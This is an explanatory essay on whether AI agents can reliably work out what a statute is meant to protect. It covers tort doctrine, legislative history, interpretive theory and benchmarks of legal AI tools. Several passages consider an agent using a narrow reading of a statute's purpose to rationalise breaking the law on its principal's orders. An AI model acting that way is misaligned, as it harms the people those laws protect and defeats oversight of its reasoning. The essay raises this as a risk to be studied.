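# Can an AI agent reliably determine what a statute is meant to protect?

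## What a protective-purpose test asks of an AI agent

Many statutes exist to protect against a particular harm, such as injuries to factory workers or the spread of infection among livestock being shipped. Courts sometimes have to identify this protective purpose before they can decide the legal consequences of breaking the statute. The best-known example comes from negligence, the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that deals with careless harm. Most American states treat breaking a safety statute as negligence in itself, but only if the victim belongs to the group the legislature meant to protect and suffered the kind of harm it meant to prevent. A rule that depends on a statute's purpose in this way is a protective-purpose test.

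AI agents could give the test a new use. An AI agent carries out tasks on a computer for a principal, the person or organisation whose instructions it takes, and principals sometimes want things that the law forbids. Suppose an agent's designers told it to refuse any order that would break a law protecting people from harm, and to obey otherwise. The agent would then have to make a runtime judgment, working out by itself in the middle of a task what a statute is for. No judge would check its conclusion before it acted.

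### Which laws should bind an agent

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for "law-following AIs", agents that stay loyal to their principals but refuse illegal orders and illegal means. It contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which break the law for a principal whenever that serves the principal's goals. Human agents already work under a similar limit. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a commentary on the proposal, agency law rests on the assumption that an agent keeps an independent duty to follow the law.

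O'Keefe and colleagues would first apply the proposal to central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law. They suspect that obeying literally every law would be too burdensome, and they think it far more important that an agent refrain from murder, or follow the constitution when it acts for a government, than that it refrain from jaywalking. They leave open which other laws an agent should follow, how it should decide whether an act is illegal, and how much legal risk it may take.

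A designer could choose the laws by listing them. A list is easy to inspect, but someone has to go through the statute book to write it, and again when legislatures amend the statutes. The alternative is a criterion that sorts laws by some feature they have. *BMMS* (2026), a method for measuring whether language models comply with policies, counts an obligation only if an AI assistant could keep or break it in a single response or tool call. Three judges from three providers applied this criterion to 1,003 obligations. A majority admitted 489, but all three agreed on only 309 of those. They split on the other 180 even though it is much easier to tell whether an assistant could break a rule in one step than what a legislature wanted to protect.

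A protective-purpose test, borrowed from tort law, could serve as another such criterion, though nobody appears to have proposed it for AI agents. It would fit existing research on using law to align AI systems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes three ways to do this: legal rules can supply the content, legal methods can guide a system's reasoning, and legal concepts can serve as a blueprint for its design. The test would combine the first two by using a legal method to choose which legal rules bind the agent. This is appealing because the choice would depend on why each law exists. The agent would have to follow laws against poisoning the water supply, but probably not a rule about the colour of a filing form.

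### Whom the statute protects, and from what

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), an influential summary of American tort law, gives the test in section 14. Someone who breaks a statute without excuse is negligent if the statute is "designed to protect against the type of accident the actor's conduct causes" and the victim is "within the class of persons the statute is designed to protect". A court must therefore decide whom the statute protects and from what harm, and the violation settles the question of negligence only if the case fits both answers.

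A statute's protective purpose is often obvious. In *Campbell v Gordon* (2016), the UK Supreme Court quoted Lord Kinnear's 1912 remarks on a coal mining statute. He thought the statute was plainly meant to make mine owners provide for the safety of the men working in their mines.

*Gorris v Scott*, an English case of 1874, is the classic example of a mismatch. The Privy Council had required pens on ships that carried livestock, under the *Contagious Diseases (Animals) Act 1869*. A shipowner sailed without them, and the sea swept some of the plaintiff's sheep overboard. The court assumed for the sake of argument that pens would have saved the sheep, as the plaintiff claimed, but he still lost. In the judgment published by the Incorporated Council of Law Reporting (ICLR), Chief Baron Kelly held that Parliament had passed the Act "merely for sanitary purposes", to stop infected animals from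 infecting others. Baron Pollock added that pens might well be useful for keeping animals on board, but "they were never intended for that purpose". In *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, Geistfeld (2014) traces the two limits in section 14 to this case. He notes that the plaintiff could fail on either limit, since the law protected owners whose animals caught a disease on the ship and his had drowned.

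A finding that a statute's protective purpose does not cover a case has different consequences for an agent than for a court. The shipowner in *Gorris* did not have to pay for the sheep, but the court assumed he had still disobeyed the order. The Texas Supreme Court drew the same distinction in *Perry v. S.N.* (1998), which Open Casebook's *Class 13* reprints. It said that everyone has a duty to obey the criminal law, in the sense that the state may prosecute those who do not, and that this differs from a duty in tort. In tort, such a finding leaves the statute and any penalties it carries in force. If an agent used the same finding to decide whether it had to obey the statute, it would be free to break the statute on its principal's orders, so a mistake would do more harm.

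An agent also has to apply the test before any harm occurs. The judges in *Gorris* knew how the sheep had died, but an agent deciding whether to load a ship without pens does not know whether the voyage will end in an outbreak, a storm or a safe arrival. It can only ask whether the breach might lead to a harm the legislature meant to prevent. Penned animals are less likely to infect one another, so the pen rule would bind it. Under this forward-looking test, most safety rules would bind the agent until someone tells it that the danger is absent. If the principal writes that a vet has certified every animal healthy, the agent may reason that there is no disease to prevent, that drowning lies outside the statute's purpose, and that it can sail without pens.

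The filter can also leave out laws that should bind the agent. Geistfeld compares how American and English courts classify traffic rules. American courts hold that speed limits protect other motorists and pedestrians, so an injured pedestrian can rely on them. An English court held in 1923 that traffic regulations were "provisions for the benefit of the whole public" and protected no particular class. Drivers have the same obligation in both countries, but an agent whose filter used the English reading would conclude that speed limits do not bind it. The filter would also exclude much of constitutional law, because limits on government powers seldom specify a class of victims or a type of accident. Yet O'Keefe and colleagues put constitutional law near the top of their list. A designer who adopted the filter would need another way to bind the agent to such laws.

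### A court's position and an agent's

*Perry v. S.N.* illustrates the process behind a judicial finding. The parents of two children sued three people who had allegedly seen abuse connected with a Texas day-care centre and failed to report it, a crime under state law. The trial court dismissed the claim. A court of appeals revived it, in conflict with three other Texas courts of appeals, and the state's supreme court took the case to settle the disagreement. The statute's purpose was easy to identify because the original 1971 version declared that it was meant to protect children from abuse and neglect, and the court answered yes to both threshold questions. It then asked whether liability would be "fair, workable, and wise", and decided against the parents.

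An agent has no opposing lawyer to point out a clause it overlooked and no higher court to correct it before its decision has consequences, and it may have only seconds to decide. Its facts often come from the party that wants the act done. But under the *Restatement*, not knowing the facts that made a statute apply is an excuse only if the person also had no reason to know them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that, in negligence, a document the defendant drafted does not determine what a reasonable person in its position would have foreseen. At trial, the principal's note about healthy animals would be one piece of evidence, open to cross-examination, but it may be all the evidence the agent has. None of the five excuses in the *Restatement* covers an honest mistake about what a statute is for.

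People also apply statutes on the spot, so the contrast shouldn't be overstated. In *Tedla v. Ellman*, a 1939 New York case that Open Casebook also reprints, a woman and her brother were walking along a divided highway after dark. A statute required pedestrians to keep to the left. They used the right-hand roadway, where there were few cars, while heavy Sunday traffic filled the other, and a car hit them from behind. The driver's side argued that the violation barred their claims. The court disagreed, reasoning that the legislature had made the rule for pedestrians' safety and could not have wanted them to follow it into greater danger. So a purpose can justify departing from the words of a rule, and walkers can make the right choice without a lawyer. But a jury and two appellate courts examined that choice afterwards, and two judges of the highest court dissented.

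An agent could narrow the gap somewhat by looking up statutes and cases and by consulting lawyers when the question is hard, as O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to do. They also point out that someone has to be able to tell whether an agent tried in good faith to interpret the law or merely rationalised what it was going to do anyway. More research by the agent would not remove this difficulty. Claims about purpose are easy to use as rationalisations, because a narrow enough account of what a statute protects will excuse almost any breach.

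### Three standards of reliability

Whether an agent can make this judgment reliably depends on the standard used to assess its answer. Under one standard, correctness in law, the agent must attribute to the statute the purpose that the legal materials best support, and apply that purpose properly. Under another, agreement with the courts, it must reach the result a competent court would reach on the same facts. A weaker standard, consistency, requires only that the same legal question get the same answer when someone rewords it, runs it again or puts it to another model.

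Geistfeld's survey of American cases shows that a legally correct answer about what a statute protects can differ from what courts decide, in both directions. Many cities require owners to clear snow from the pavement in front of their land. A pedestrian who slips on the ice seems to be exactly the person such an ordinance protects, yet courts often refuse to let the pedestrian rely on it. The reverse happened in *Harned v. Dura Corp.*, a 1983 Alaska case in which an air tank that violated a safety code exploded and injured a man at his workplace. The manufacturer objected that the code dealt with places of public assembly, but the court let the injured man rely on it. Geistfeld's explanation is that American courts in these cases borrow the legislature's judgment about safety at their own discretion rather than carry out a legislative command, so the statute's purpose guides them without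 fully deciding the outcome. Yowell (1997), in *Judicial Discretion in Adopting Legislative Standards*, likewise stresses that a court may decline to use a statute that passes the test, such as an unrepealed six-mile-an-hour speed limit.

An agent could thus identify every purpose correctly and still fail to match the courts. It could also learn to match them by copying findings that were not quite true. Geistfeld quotes the tort scholar Clarence Morris, who observed that some courts avoid the test by crediting the legislature with an intention it "probably never had". Agreement with courts is also an incomplete measure. O'Keefe and colleagues, who consider having an agent predict what a court would hold, point out that some rules binding the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court.

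A tester can measure an agent's consistency without an answer key. If two runs on the same statute and the same facts produce opposite findings, the agent is not reliable, because at least one finding is wrong by any standard that allows a single right answer. Consistency is not enough, however, since a model that gave "public safety" as the purpose of every statute would be perfectly consistent and useless. To be fully reliable, an agent must also be correct by a stated standard, either the law's best reading or the holding of a competent court.

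### The steps of the judgment

To reach a finding the agent has to do four things in order, and *Gorris* shows what each involves.

1. Find the evidence of purpose. In *Gorris* it was on the face of the Act, whose long title speaks of "preventing the introduction or spreading of Contagious or Infectious Diseases" among animals.
2. Choose a method of interpretation. Textualists hold to the meaning of the enacted words, while purposivists read the words so as to carry out the aims behind them, and the two may give different weight to the same evidence.
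3. Choose a purpose. "Stop the spread of disease" and "bring livestock safely to port" both describe something that pens do. The owner of the sheep loses under the narrower description and wins under the broader one.
4. Apply that purpose to the facts, which means deciding who might suffer from the breach, how, and whether the statute covers those people and that harm.

The title of the 1869 Act made all of this fairly easy. The statute's purpose is harder to identify in a torts exercise from Rutgers. A woman has violated a statute about blowing horns, and students must decide whether the legislature meant to protect people in the street, such as water-department workers, or hospital patients who needed quiet. According to the exercise, "We'll probably never know for certain", so students have to judge which purpose is likelier.

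## Finding the evidence of a statute's purpose

The horn exercise is hard because the students have only the rule itself. Outside a classroom, an interpreter can also look at the rest of the statute, earlier court decisions, statements by the agency that enforces the statute, and sometimes a record of how the legislature made the law. These sources differ in what they show about who is protected and from what, and in how easily an agent could obtain them during a task.

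### The enacted text

An interpreter starts with the operative text, the words that command or forbid something. A rule's scope can hint at whom its makers had in mind. A North Carolina regulation banned telephone booths from highway rights-of-way (the strips of public land containing a road and its verges) except in rest areas and truck weigh stations. In 1988 a truck crossed the centre line after a collision and hit a woman using a booth 25 feet from the edge of the road. The phone company had put the booth there in breach of the regulation. Her claim depended on whether the regulation was meant to protect pedestrians or only motorists who might leave the road and hit a booth, but the text did not state its purpose.

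The state's Court of Appeals held that pedestrians were outside the protected class. One judge dissented, and the state's supreme court reversed, reasoning that the ban covered much more land than motorists use and that a booth naturally attracts people on foot. This is sensible, but the text also supports the Court of Appeals' reading. The statute that authorised the regulation refers to obstructions that may "contribute to the hazard upon any of the said highways", which could easily mean a hazard to traffic.

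A purpose clause or preamble, in which the legislature declares its aims, can prevent such disputes. The one in *Perry v. S.N.* named both the people protected and the harm. Many declarations are less helpful. A clause about "public health, safety and welfare" fits almost any victim, and a declaration for a whole act may not explain each section in it. These clauses usually appear at the start of an act, so an agent that retrieves only the section it is applying won't see them.

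Titles and structure give weaker hints. The long title of the 1869 livestock Act largely settled *Gorris*, and a rule among provisions on factory machinery probably protects factory workers. Judges of all schools read a provision in the context of the surrounding statute, according to *Statutory Interpretation* (Brannon, 2023), a guide written for Congress. But arguments from structure tend to assume that one careful author arranged the whole statute. Gluck and Bressman (2013), in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, surveyed 137 congressional staffers, most of them lawyers who help to draft bills, and found that this assumption is often wrong. Different committees write different parts of a statute, and drafters knowingly repeat themselves to satisfy political interests. An agent should therefore be slow to conclude that a word has the same scope in every section, or that an extra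 phrase must protect an extra group.

The penalty shows how seriously the legislature took a breach, but seldom whom it wanted to protect. Breaking the telephone-booth rule was a misdemeanour, so the breach was negligence in itself under North Carolina law, but the penalty did not show whether the rule was meant to protect pedestrians.

### Earlier decisions and agency statements

A court decision on the same statute is often the best evidence an agent can find, because a judge has already heard both sides. More often the nearest decision concerns a similar statute, and someone has to judge how similar it is. In the telephone-booth case, the supreme court relied on its own 1966 ruling about weight limits on bridges. An overloaded truck had caused a bridge to collapse, killing a construction worker who was standing on it. The court held that the weight limit protected people on foot as well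 as drivers, although the statute did not mention people on foot. The 1966 ruling took its account of the purpose from a 1952 Virginia decision, which it quoted. A finding about purpose can thus be reused in another state and for a different kind of statute, and an agent that reads only the latest decision may not notice this.

Brannon points out that agencies are often the first official interpreters of a statute because they have to apply it before any dispute reaches court. Their guidance and enforcement practice can show what problem a law addresses and how it works day to day. Brannon also reports that two legal scholars have proposed giving special weight to how the people bound by a law have acted under it, particularly when they acted against their own interests. For instance, if shipowners had always built pens strong enough to hold animals in a storm, that would be some evidence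 that they understood the rule to cover drowning.

Federal courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administers. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in 2024, when it overruled the doctrine named after the 1984 *Chevron* case. Even under *Chevron*, judges regularly rejected agency readings that conflicted with the text. An AI agent that learned the law from older material could easily give agency statements too much weight.

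### How legislative history is made and ranked

Legislative history is the record of how a statute was made. In the US Congress, a committee usually holds hearings on a bill, debates and amends it in sessions called markups, and publishes a report explaining it. The full chamber then debates the bill. If the two chambers pass different versions, a conference committee may reconcile them and issue its own report. Other countries keep comparable records. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), a study of Czech court decisions, lists explanatory memoranda and transcripts of parliamentary debates among the documents that courts cite as evidence of the lawmaker's intent.

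Legislative history often bears directly on a statute's purpose. More than 90% of the staffers in Gluck and Bressman's survey said that drafters use it to explain what a statute is for. Some said that details and examples go into the committee report because they would look out of place in a statute. A report may therefore name the accident that prompted a bill, or the workers it was supposed to help, even if the statute does not.

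The staffers trusted some kinds of document more than others, and rated seven kinds as follows. The rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding and because some staffers gave no rating.

| Type of legislative history | Very reliable | Somewhat reliable | Not reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference reports | 71% | 22% | 4% |
| Committee reports supporting the bill | 69% | 28% | 2% |
| Committee reports opposing the bill | 29% | 48% | 19% |
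| Hearing transcripts | 20% | 50% | 27% |
| Floor statements supporting the bill | 14% | 61% | 24% |
| Floor statements by party leaders | 12% | 53% | 34% |
| Floor statements opposing the bill | 7% | 45% | 47% |

Courts rank the material in roughly the same way. They generally put committee reports above floor debate, reasoning that a report reflects the shared understanding of the members who studied the bill rather than one speaker's view. The Supreme Court has given considerable weight to statements by a bill's sponsor. About a tenth of the staffers volunteered that sponsors and senior committee members deserve more trust than other speakers.

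A ranking by type of document is only a rough guide. Congress amends most bills before passing them, so a committee report may explain a clause that Congress later removed. Almost two thirds of the staffers said that legislative history is most reliable when it dates from close to the bill's passage, and some preferred floor statements to the committee report when a bill had changed substantially on the floor. An agent would need to match each document to the version of the bill that became law. Earlier versions of the statute are safer evidence. Brannon explains that courts give them more weight because Congress enacted them too, and that courts presume an amendment was meant to change something.

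### The dispute over its trustworthiness

Critics of legislative history object first that Congress enacts the text of a bill, not the committee's report on it. Justice Antonin Scalia, the best-known critic on the Supreme Court, argued that judges should look for the meaning of the text rather than for what legislators intended. Defenders reply that Congress itself relies on these documents. Some of the congressional staffers Gluck and Bressman surveyed said that members are more likely to base their votes on a summary than on the text. On several committees, including Senate Finance and House Budget, members vote on a plain-language description of the bill and never on its statutory wording. The survey also suggests that the staff who write the reports work more closely with elected members than do the non-partisan lawyers who write much of the text. This evidence undermines the idea that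 the text reflects what members wanted more faithfully than the reports do, but the formal objection still stands because both chambers ultimately vote on the text.

Courts often say that they will consult legislative history only if the text is ambiguous. This compromise is harder to apply under a protective-purpose test. The telephone-booth rule, for example, clearly specified what it prohibited but not whom it protected. An agent that checked only whether the duty was clear would never consult the legislative history, even though it was trying to determine whom the rule protected.

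Another worry is that lobbyists, staffers or legislators may plant statements in the record to win in court what they could not win in a vote. One way to do this is through a colloquy, a scripted exchange between members on the floor. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court noted that an exchange between two senators appeared to have entered the record after the debate ended. The staffers knew of such practices, and one said of colloquies meant to win over a wavering member that "people will say anything at that point". Yet they regarded some scripted exchanges as very reliable, particularly those between a committee's chair and its senior member from the other party, because these recorded an agreement both sides had worked out. They were much less worried about rogue staffers, who they said would lose their jobs if they misrepresented their members.

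This reply helps a court more than it helps an agent. The staffers separated honest statements from planted ones partly by reputation, and 13% mentioned the identity, age or experience of whoever wrote the document. Outsiders rarely know these things. An agent can still follow some of the staffers' rules of thumb, such as preferring documents that both parties produced and distrusting statements inserted without notice.

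The third objection is that courts can quote the record selectively. The record of a major bill is long and often contradictory, and Judge Harold Leventhal compared using it to "looking over a crowd and picking out your friends". *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) shows how much can depend on which passages a court picks. Read literally, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 arguably protected white employees as well as black ones from racial discrimination in training programmes. The Supreme Court quoted individual senators and a committee report to show that Congress had wanted to remedy racial injustice against black Americans, and upheld an employer's plan to train more black workers. Critics complained that the majority had put this purpose above the Act's others.

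Defenders answer that ranking the sources leaves judges less room to pick among them. A judge who has to start from the committee report cannot just choose the most convenient speech. Most of the staffers also saw legislative history as a limit on judges' discretion, and they opposed free-ranging interpretation by purpose. But the limit works only if the interpreter reads the whole record. An agent that works from search excerpts, or from documents its principal supplied, may never see the passages that support a different reading.

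The survey is limited as evidence because committee staff produce most legislative history, so many of the 92% of respondents who called it useful to courts were judging their own work. However, 79% of respondents from the non-partisan drafting offices, who seldom write legislative history, also called it useful. Manning (2015) considered the findings illuminating but replied that they do not remove the reasons for doubting that a legislature has a collective intent. On balance, the survey supports careful use of committee and conference reports but gives little support to relying on a stray floor speech.

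### Statutes with little or no record

Congress leaves an unusually full record. Many state legislatures publish no committee reports, and a town council may leave only minutes. States and towns write many of the rules at issue in protective-purpose cases, such as traffic laws and ordinances about clearing snow. The North Carolina court cited no drafting record for the telephone-booth rule, which came from a highway department manual. Even federal statutes can have thin records. More than half of Gluck and Bressman's respondents said that legislative history plays a different role in omnibus bills, which combine the work of several committees. Omnibus bills have less legislative history, and what exists is often confused.

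An agent can easily misread a missing record. It might find no mention of pedestrians in the available documents and conclude that the legislature did not mean to protect them, when nobody wrote the discussion down or nobody put it online. Gluck and Bressman found that the Supreme Court has also drawn conclusions from silence in the legislative history of omnibus laws, without allowing for how such bills are made.

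Old statutes are difficult for a different reason. The record, if it survives, describes the danger that legislators saw at the time, which may have since disappeared or changed. The six-mile-an-hour speed limit that Yowell discusses still had a discernible safety purpose long after the limit stopped making sense. Shobe (2014) argues that interpreters should consider when Congress drafted a statute, because its drafting process has become much more professional. On that view, the same gap or odd phrase could mean more in a recent law than in an old one.

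Some provisions have expired but remain in the published code. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Michigan, whose code still contains a formula for unemployment benefits that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. An AI research tool reported it as the state's current method. An agent could make the same mistake with a safety rule and try to identify the purpose of a law that is no longer in force.

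### How well models find the material

Early tests of models on legal questions, such as the 2023 benchmark LegalBench, mostly used single questions and gave the models no sources to consult. Under those conditions, models often made things up, errors that researchers call hallucinations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson rechecked 300 answers from an earlier study for *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026). The study had asked models to state the main holding of a case from its citation, and only 42 of the answers were free of hallucinations. Later research, including work by Magesh and colleagues in 2025, studied tools that search legal databases before they answer.

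The rate of invented case citations has not fallen steadily across ChatGPT models, although Corbo (2026), in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, expects hallucinations to become rarer as the technology improves. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, released between 2023 and 2025, and checked more than 8,000 case citations. Early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The researchers counted only cases that did not exist or whose names did not match their references, so their rates leave out real cases cited for things the courts had not held. They also found over 1,000 court filings with invented citations. They did not test citations to statutes or committee reports, but an agent that invented a sentence in a committee report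 could wrongly exclude a group of people from a law's protection.

A second model can check citations, though not dependably. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs and asked AI agents to find them. GPT-5, working with search tools, found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. Some false alarms arose because a real case was missing from the free database the agents used. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of such cases as errors, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5. Gemini, the weaker model, was treating a gap in the database as proof that the case did not exist, and it might treat a gap in a legislative archive the same way.

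Finding the right statute is a separate problem. Afane and colleagues tested three research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law and compared the answers with a survey that US Department of Labor lawyers compiled. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%.

| Tool | Accuracy | Share of true provisions found |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% |
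| STARA | 83% | 87% |

Westlaw's tool found most of the provisions but also reported many that did not exist. On one question, it repeatedly mistook laws about deducting child support from benefits for laws about recovering overpaid food stamps. Some of the authors had helped build STARA, a research system. When they rechecked its errors, 135 of its 181 apparent false positives turned out to be real provisions that the government lawyers had missed, which raised its accuracy to 92%. They did not recheck the other two tools as fully, so the 92% is not comparable with those tools' figures.

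To save computation, STARA first filtered the codes by set phrases, so it missed some provisions that states had worded differently. An agent searching for the phrase "the purpose of this act" would likewise miss declarations of purpose that use other words. STARA was also slow for a runtime judgment, taking about 20 minutes to answer five questions for a single state.

Agents score lower on tests of complete research tasks than on tests of single steps. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 413 open-ended, expert-written questions about US law. An answer passed only if it met every required criterion and its cited authorities were verified. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of the questions, and agents did worse when they had to reconcile conflicting authorities. The standard is strict, since a mostly correct answer fails if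 it misses one authority. But one missing authority can reverse a finding about purpose. The telephone-booth case, for example, would have gone differently if nobody had thought of the bridge.

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) examined every step that 18 agents took on questions of Chinese law and found at least one hallucination in 89% to 99% of runs. These rates are for hard cases, because the researchers kept closed questions only if six other models had failed them on every attempt. They counted procedural mistakes, such as misreading a search result, as well as false statements of law. Some agents reached the right answer for the wrong reason, which a test that checked only the final answer about a protected class would miss.

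### How well models read it

Once an agent has the right document, it has to recognise which passages bear on purpose. *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (2026) tested part of this skill by having four models label the kinds of argument in sentences from rulings of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Each score, out of 100, combined the share of a model's labels that were right with the share of true examples it found. The models averaged 82.9 on arguments from wording, but only 70.2 on arguments from a law's history and 70.9 on arguments from its objective purpose. They were noticeably worse at recognising the two kinds of argument most relevant to a statute's purpose, even though the court had already spelled out its reasoning in these passages.

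Other projects have built tools that could help find evidence of a statute's purpose, but have not tested them for this. *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (2025) includes prompts for extracting judges' reasoning about vague terms from past rulings, which could help an agent collect earlier findings on a statute. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) presents CongressRA, an agent that retrieves bill details, legislative actions and summaries for the US Congress. The paper demonstrates the agent by measuring how often Congress failed to act on prominent issues. CongressRA's searchable summaries only cover bills introduced since 2012, so they would not help with most older safety laws.

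There appears to be no published test of whether a model can recover a statute's purpose from its legislative record. The closest is a small Romanian study by Lucau and Voicu (2026), *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* They gave six models the content of 15 changes to the law and asked each to write the likely official rationale. Another model then compared their answers with the real explanatory memoranda, which the six had not seen. The three best models averaged just over 4.6 out of 5 for overall closeness, and the other three between 3.75 and 4.0. Scores were highest for routine changes, such as those implementing European Union directives, and lowest for politically unusual ones, such as funding for a particular religious institution. For the unusual changes, the models tended to give plausible reasons that were not the real ones.

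The high averages call for some caution because the grading model never gave less than 3 and tended to give longer answers higher marks. More importantly, the study measured how well models guess a law's rationale from its content, which is what an agent would have to do if it found no record. Guessing works when a law follows a familiar pattern, but it is riskier when the actual purpose is narrower than the obvious one. A model that saw only the rule requiring pens on livestock ships might well answer that the rule was meant to keep the animals safe at sea, the purpose the court in *Gorris* rejected.

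## Textualist and purposivist ways of reading the evidence

Two interpreters can read the same statute, reports and cases and still disagree about the statute's purpose. Sometimes this is because the evidence is weak. But lawyers also disagree about which documents an interpreter should consult, and about what to do when a statute's apparent purpose doesn't match its words. Textualism and purposivism are the two main positions. An agent looking for protective purposes would have to adopt one of them, or a mixture, before it could weigh the evidence.

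### When the words go further than the purpose

In 1885 Congress made it illegal to pay for or encourage a foreigner's move to the United States under an existing contract "to perform labor or service of any kind". Two years later a New York church hired an English clergyman, E. Walpole Warren, as its rector, and the government sued the church for the penalty. In *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892), Justice David Brewer of the U.S. Supreme Court conceded that the contract was within the letter of the law. A rector performs a service, and the words "of any kind" left little room for a narrow reading. Another section exempted actors, artists, lecturers, singers and domestic servants, which suggested that Congress meant to cover every other occupation.

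The church won anyway. Brewer reasoned that conduct can fall "within the letter of the statute and yet not within the statute" if it lies outside the law's spirit and its makers' intention. As evidence of that spirit, he cited the Act's title, which referred to "labor", a word he thought an ordinary reader would take to mean manual work. He also considered the problem that led to the Act. Employers were bringing in unskilled workers on low wages, which reduced the pay of workers already in the country, and nobody had complained to Congress about a surplus of clergymen. Brewer then argued at length that Americans were a religious people, so no legislature could have meant to act against religion. That part of the opinion shows how easily a judge can mistake his own convictions for the legislature's purpose.

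Brewer found that the Act was meant to protect American manual workers from falling wages and worse conditions, neither of which an English rector threatened. Although the case did not involve tort, this purpose has the form that a protective-purpose test requires, since it identifies both a protected group and the harm to be prevented.

Brewer also quoted a Senate committee report that each school can use. The committee would have preferred "manual labor" or "manual service", but it kept the broader wording because it wanted the bill to pass before Congress adjourned, and it expected courts to read the words narrowly. A purposivist can treat this as close to proof of what Congress meant. A textualist can reply that Congress had narrower words available and enacted the broader ones, and that a committee report can't change the text of a bill.

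Some of the opinion's older examples are easier to accept. A law in Bologna punished anyone who drew blood in the streets, but commentators agreed that it did not apply to a surgeon who opened the vein of a man who had collapsed there. An English statute made it a felony to break out of prison, but interpreters did not apply it to a prisoner escaping a fire. In both cases, interpreters used the law's purpose to excuse someone who had broken its literal words. An agent that used a protective-purpose test to decide which laws bind it would do this routinely.

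### What each school tells an interpreter to do

The classic statement of purposivism comes from Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, who taught at Harvard Law School in the mid-twentieth century. They asked judges to presume, unless the text unmistakably shows otherwise, that a legislature consists of reasonable people "pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably" (Congressional Research Service, 2018). A judge who follows them works out what problem the legislature faced and attributes to the statute an aim that reasonable legislators would have had. The judge then chooses the reading that best serves this aim and checks whether it gives coherent results in other cases.

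An interpreter can use the presumption when the record is empty, but can't use it to choose between two reasonable purposes. Reasonable legislators might require pens on a livestock ship to stop disease from spreading or to stop animals from falling overboard, and only evidence can show which purpose they had in mind.

Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, takes purposivism further in *Purposive Interpretation in Law* (2005). He argues that a statute's purpose combines what its makers wanted with what a reasonable legislature would want, given the legal system's basic values. A statute read this way could protect people whom the enacting legislature never considered.

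The best-known modern statement of textualism is *Reading Law* (2012), by Justice Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner. Kovner (2026) reports in *Are We All Textualists Now?* that they describe textualists as readers who take meaning from the governing text and refuse to speculate about purposes from outside it or about whether the result is desirable. This doesn't make them literalists. Nelson (2005) points out in *What Is Textualism?* that all textualists want to read words in context, and that even their critics agree the words matter.

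Manning (2006) argues in *What Divides Textualists from Purposivists?* that the real difference between the two is which kind of context they put first. Textualists give priority to semantic context, or evidence about how a reasonable person uses words, while purposivists give priority to policy context, or evidence about how a reasonable person solves problems. In *Holy Trinity*, a textualist would ask how people in 1885 used the phrase "labor or service of any kind", while a purposivist would ask what was wrong with the labour market.

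Manning defends the textualist order of priority with an argument about compromise. A bill needs votes from people who want different things, and some will agree only if it stops short of its main goal, at a point recorded in its words. If judges adjust those words to fit the statute's overall aim better, legislators can no longer write limits that judges will follow. Suppose a safety law covers factory workers but leaves out farm workers because members from farming districts would otherwise have voted it down. A reader who asked only what safety policy would be sensible might read the law to cover farm workers too.

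Purposivists reply that Congress passes laws to make policy, and that judges respect the legislature more by attending to that policy than by treating every detail of the wording as a negotiated term. Their critics answer that a judge who is free to look past the text can find whatever purpose supports the result the judge wants. The argument from compromise is strongest where a text sets an explicit limit, as the exemptions in the 1885 Act did, and much weaker where it sets none, as in the many safety rules that specify what people must do but not whom the rules protect.

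### Whether a legislature can intend anything

The *Restatement* refers to the people a statute is "designed to protect", which suggests that someone intended to protect them. In 1930 the legal scholar Max Radin argued that a genuine legislative intent is rare at best, and that the records of a legislature's proceedings could not reveal it anyway. James Landis replied the same year that legislatures ordinarily do have an intent and that the records show it. He distinguished intent as meaning (how legislators expected people to understand the words) from intent as purpose (what they wanted the statute to achieve).

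In *Legislative Intent* (1966), MacCallum found the followers of both men unconvincing. Those who sided with Radin stopped talking about legislative intent but kept referring freely to the purposes and policies of statutes. They never showed why his argument didn't apply to purposes and policies too. So a protective-purpose test does not avoid Radin's objection just because it uses the word "purpose".

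The title of a 1992 article by the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"*, became the slogan for the objection that many people's aims do not add up to one aim. Suppose a third of the members vote to require livestock pens to prevent disease, a third to prevent drowning, and the rest because pen-makers live in their districts. The rule passes unanimously even though no purpose has majority support.

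Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, thinks this argument rests on a mistake, since a group's intention need not be the sum of its members' attitudes. A company can intend to settle a lawsuit because its general counsel does, even if others there have never heard of the case. Defenders of legislative intent have used the same comparison. Victoria Nourse, in *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy*, dismisses the sceptics' position as "cheap intent skepticism". She argues that groups like Congress make decisions, and that evidence of the legislative context shows what those decisions mean. Richard Ekins offers a different defence in *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012), where he holds that legislators jointly adopt the plan in the bill before them, so the plan is the legislature's intention even if the members' private motives differ.

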